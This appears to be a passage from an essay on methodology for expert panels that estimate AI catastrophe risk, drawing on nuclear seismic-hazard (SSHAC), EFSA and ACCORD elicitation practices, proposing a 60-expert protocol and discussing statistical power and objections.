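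Investigators first attributed the gap to three technical differences: the smallest earthquake each study counted, the models of how the ground shakes, and a correction for local soil that only Livermore had made. These explained the different results but not why competent analysts with similar data had chosen such different inputs. Further work at Livermore traced the problem to how each study had elicited its experts' judgments. Once the researchers allowed for that, the gap between the average hazard curves shrank from orders of magnitude to small factors.

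This is one of the clearest cases of agenda-setting power in a field where the answers matter. It wasn't a randomized experiment, and one of the two parties did the investigating. But without a change in the science, it is hard to see what else could have closed so much of the gap. The ranking of sites also held despite the difference in method.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and two other sponsors set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published its guidelines in 1997. According to the NRC, the committee's most important conclusion was that differences in results came from procedure rather than technical disagreements. The guidelines define four levels of study. The table follows their current form in the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018).

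| Level | Who builds the model | Contact with outside experts | Peer reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A team of about two | Little or none | About two |
| 2 | A small team | Individual conversations | Two or more |
| 3 | Teams of five or more | Workshops | Four to seven |
| 4 | Several experts or small teams, each with its own model | Workshops | Four to seven |

The technical integrators, who evaluate the evidence and build the model, have the most power. They must represent the full range of defensible interpretations, including ones they don't share. Outside experts help them in two separate roles. Resource experts present data without arguing for a conclusion, while proponent experts argue for a particular model and defend it against questions. The integrators then decide which models to include and how much weight to give each. At Level 4, a technical facilitator integrator guides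 several experts or teams who each do this separately, then combines their models, usually with equal weights.

Reviewers follow the work as it happens, which the guidelines call participatory peer review. At Level 3 they read the project plan, attend the workshops and question the integrators about a preliminary model at the third workshop. At the end they write a closure letter stating whether the team followed the procedure and justified its technical decisions. They aren't supposed to ask whether they would have built the same model. The original guidelines allowed reviewers of simpler studies to wait until the end. The NRC now requires earlier involvement at every level, because a serious omission discovered at the end could mean repeating almost the whole study.

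The guidelines also include a precaution against anchoring. Early in a project, the analyst can show experts how much each assumption changes the hazard relative to a base case, while hiding the hazard itself. The experts learn which issues matter without learning which answer would be convenient. An AI facilitator could do the same by reporting that an assumption doubles the risk, without saying whether the risk rises from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%.

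The procedure is demanding but workable. After the Fukushima disaster, US plant owners reassessed their earthquake hazards, and every US nuclear power plant now has a Level 3 study to draw on. But the NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the range of defensible views, so confidence in the results rests on following the process and on the reviewers' endorsement. In *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*, Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009) likewise call the aim of representing a whole technical community with a few experts "unproven". Their admission is more convincing because two of the five authors had sat on the original committee.

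The procedure does not remove the influence of whoever chooses the participants, either. At a workshop that Hanks and colleagues summarize, Julian Bommer, who served as an expert on a Swiss Level 4 study, said that replacing any one of the ground-motion experts with certain other European seismologists "could have completely sabotaged the process".

A National Research Council panel found that the committee's own documentation also had a gap. The final report did not explain how the committee derived its recommendations from earlier studies, although the panel had urged it to. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission drew on experience to supply some of what was missing. It issued more practical guidance, noting that the committee had written largely in the abstract and concentrated on Level 4.

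The biggest jump in cost comes between Levels 2 and 3, and Level 4 studies have taken three to four years. An AI panel can't take that long, because researchers' forecasts can shift by more than a decade from one annual survey to the next. The participatory review is still worth borrowing on a shorter timetable.

### What food-safety and medical researchers learned

EFSA began work in 2002 after what Lund University describes as crises of confidence in food safety. Its scientists often have to estimate quantities from little data. The *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) starts from psychological research showing that experts' unaided judgments of such quantities are often biased, especially their judgments of their own uncertainty.

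The guidance also splits the organizer's job between a steering group, which frames the question and chooses the experts and the method, and a separate elicitation group, which questions the experts. The moderator therefore can't quietly redefine the problem when the answers are inconvenient. The drawback is that a moderator who finds a question ambiguous has to go back to the people who wrote it. EFSA invited outside criticism of its own procedure through its *Public Consultation on the Draft Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2013), and an AI panel could do the same with a draft questionnaire.

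Formal elicitation seems to have been too demanding for some of EFSA's work. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin, 2024) reports on 12 courses for EFSA's staff and experts. The courses taught a semi-formal method as well as the three standard ones (Sheffield, Delphi and Cooke's), and existing working groups can use any of the four. A less rigorous procedure may do more good than a better one if busy people would follow only the less rigorous one.

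Panels of doctors decide on treatments and research priorities by consensus, but the published papers often describe the process too poorly for readers to tell what the organizers did. Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, the first reporting guideline for all consensus methods in biomedicine. Most of its 35 checklist items are about methods. Authors report, for example, how they chose the panel, how they defined consensus, and which of the panel's items they changed or removed.

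According to ISMPP, a society for medical publication professionals, the ACCORD checklist is for researchers writing up a study. By then the panel has met and the choices are final. An organizer who chose her friends as panelists can comply fully by reporting that she did. The checklist may still influence her earlier choices, because knowing she will have to list every dropped item gives her a reason to keep a record and to think twice before dropping one. The ACCORD team developed the checklist with a modified Delphi, so it was also shaped by the organizers' choices about panel, feedback and thresholds.

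### A protocol for 60 experts

An AI risk panel could combine EFSA's division of labor, the participatory review used for earthquakes, and a full published record. The version below assumes 60 experts and eight questions.

| Step | Who decides | What the organizer publishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State which decision the numbers will inform | Sponsor | Purpose, funding and contract terms |
| 2. Appoint five reviewers | Known skeptics about AI catastrophe name two, people worried about it name two, and those four choose a chair | Names, interests and who nominated whom |
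| 3. Choose the questions after an open call | A framing group. Each camp fills three places and the group fills the other two | All nominations, with reasons for each rejection |
| 4. Write two wordings and two sets of options, and pilot them | The elicitation team. Reviewers can demand another version | Drafts and pilot results |
| 5. Recruit 20 machine-learning researchers, 20 safety and governance specialists and 20 forecasters | The framing group sets the criteria. A random draw picks among eligible nominees | Criteria, and numbers invited and accepting by group and channel |
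| 6. Register the analysis | An analyst who plays no part in moderating | A dated plan naming the main version, the headline formula and the alternatives |
| 7. Collect private estimates | Random assignment to four versions | First-round answers |
| 8. Hold an anonymous discussion | The facilitator. A panelist from each side approves the summary of that side's case | The summaries and all comments |
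| 9. Collect final estimates | Every expert answers the main version, then one other | Final answers, labeled only by group |
| 10. Report | The analyst, with a signed letter from each reviewer | Headline figure, range of alternatives, subgroup results and letters |

The sponsor appoints the framing group and the elicitation team, subject to the reviewers' approval, and then withdraws. This follows the earthquake guidelines, under which a sponsor who has started a project should intervene only to deal with deadlines and deliverables or to answer questions.

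The two wordings and two sets of options make four versions, each given to 15 of the 60 people in the first round. In the final round, everyone answers the main version, which provides the headline figure. The analyst can then check whether people who started with different versions still give different answers after the discussion. If they do, the discussion did not remove the effect of the design.

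The software stores the first-round answers, but panelists don't have to justify them or explain why they changed their minds. Hanks and colleagues warn that requiring experts to document interim views could tie them to those views and discourage learning.

The registered plan should also specify when the estimates expire. The NRC treats a hazard study as a snapshot and has a procedure for deciding whether new evidence requires a minor revision or a replacement. For AI, the plan might list a few developments that would trigger a new round, such as a model passing a certain test years before the panel forecast it would.

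If each expert spends six hours, the panel needs 360 hours in total, and the whole exercise might take six months, compared with three or four for an ordinary three-round Delphi study. Paying the experts would help, since experience with earthquake studies suggests that outside experts are more likely to finish the process if they are paid.

### How little 60 people can reveal

The main price of testing several versions is precision. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the answers and *n* the number of people who get each version. At the usual 5% significance level, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about

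2.8 × *s* × √(2/*n*).

For *n* = 15, the smallest difference the organizer could reliably detect is 1.02*s*, slightly more than one standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 15 percentage points and one version produces an average of 10%, the other would have to average about 25% for the organizer to reliably detect the difference.

The assumed standard deviation of 15 points is not extreme. A standard deviation is always at least the distance between the mean and the median, which was 11.2 points for the broad extinction question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

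Counting the people above a threshold doesn't help much. If half of those who get one version put the risk at 10% or more, about 93% of those who get the other version, or 14 out of 15, would have to do the same.

The organizer can do better by changing what she compares.

| Comparison | People | Smallest difference she can expect to detect | With a standard deviation of 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
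| One of four versions with another | 15 and 15 | 1.02*s* | 15 points |
| One wording with the other, across both sets of options | 30 and 30 | 0.72*s* | 11 points |
| Each expert's answers to two versions | The same 60 | 0.23*s* | 3 points |
| Two versions in a large online pilot | 390 and 390 | 0.20*s* | 3 points |

Crossing the two wordings with the two sets of options lets every expert's answer count in both comparisons. This assumes that the wording has roughly the same effect with either set of options.

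Having everyone answer both versions gives much more statistical power. The figure in the table assumes a correlation of 0.8 between each person's two answers, which removes most of the variation between experts. But people remember what they just wrote and may want to look consistent, which would hide a real effect. They may also take the second question as a hint that their first answer was wrong, which would exaggerate the effect. The protocol therefore also collects separate first-round answers and randomizes which alternative version each person sees at the end.

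A pilot of 780 people could detect a ten-point difference in the share answering at least 10%, such as the largest difference among the three extinction wordings in the AI Impacts survey, but a panel of sixty experts almost certainly could not. However, the team would have to recruit pilot participants from outside the panel, and they may react differently from the experts. Panels of language models cost even less and can help the team decide which wordings to test on people, but they can't replace that test.

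A small split-sample test can miss a real difference, so an organizer who finds no significant one shouldn't announce that wording doesn't matter. With 15 people per version, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points either way, and she should publish that margin next to the result. The small test is still worth running because some framing effects are very large. If experts reacted to odds and percentages as the public sample did, 15 people per format would be more than enough to detect the difference.

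### Objections

Giving reviewers real authority may just move the organizer's power to whoever picks them. This could happen under the earthquake guidelines, where the sponsor appoints the project manager and may help find the chair of the review panel, and the manager and chair then choose the other reviewers. Nuclear regulators provide a further check because they can reject a finished study, but AI panels usually have no regulator to review their work.

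Having opposing camps nominate the reviewers reduces the problem, though someone still has to decide who speaks for each camp. The reviewers' powers should also be narrow. Under the protocol, they can demand an extra version of a question or criticize a decision in public, but they can't delete a version or choose the headline figure. These limits let them add to what readers learn about the design but make it much harder for them to conceal anything. Signed individual letters also help, because the single consensus view that the chair is supposed to deliver under the earthquake guidelines may hide a reviewer's dissent.

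A little evidence suggests that reviewers don't intimidate experts. Hanks and colleagues conclude from completed studies that experts need little protection from review panels and observers. Some of these authors had worked on those studies, so their conclusion is reassuring but not independent.

Another objection is that safeguards make surveys longer, and tired people give worse answers. This is a serious problem, and it worried LEAP's designers too. The only reliable way to make room for extra versions is to ask about fewer subjects. With eight questions, each in two versions, an expert gives 16 estimates in the final round, within the IDEA protocol's guideline of about 20 questions a day. Twenty-four questions in two versions would require 48 estimates. An organizer who wants to cover 24 risks could give each expert eight of them, but then only 20 people would answer each question, and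 the tests would become even weaker.

A facilitator can also measure fatigue by randomizing the order of the questions. If people who reach a question late give rounder numbers, or change fewer of their earlier answers, the survey is too long.

The hardest objection to answer is that a decision-maker who asks for one number may receive dozens. Two question wordings, two sets of answer options, three pooling rules and three ways of weighting the groups already produce 36 figures. Someone who dislikes the headline figure can pick whichever alternative suits her, and an official with ten minutes to read the report may give up.

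Much of this depends on presentation. The registered plan specifies a single headline figure, and the summary reports it with the range of the alternatives, for example 8% (4% to 13%). A regulator who would act on any risk above 3% can act, because every version of the figure is higher. For a regulator whose threshold is 10%, the study's design affects the decision. She may find that inconvenient, but if the summary gave only the 8%, she would not know that the design mattered to her decision.

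The range is useful only if every figure in it comes from a defensible design. The NRC tells integrators to leave out models they consider indefensible instead of giving them a low weight, and the same rule would keep careless or far-fetched alternatives from widening the range. An organizer could abuse the rule by calling every inconvenient alternative indefensible, so the reviewers should see the list before anyone sees the answers. Even then, the range covers only the designs somebody tried, and an untried question or panel might have produced a figure outside it.
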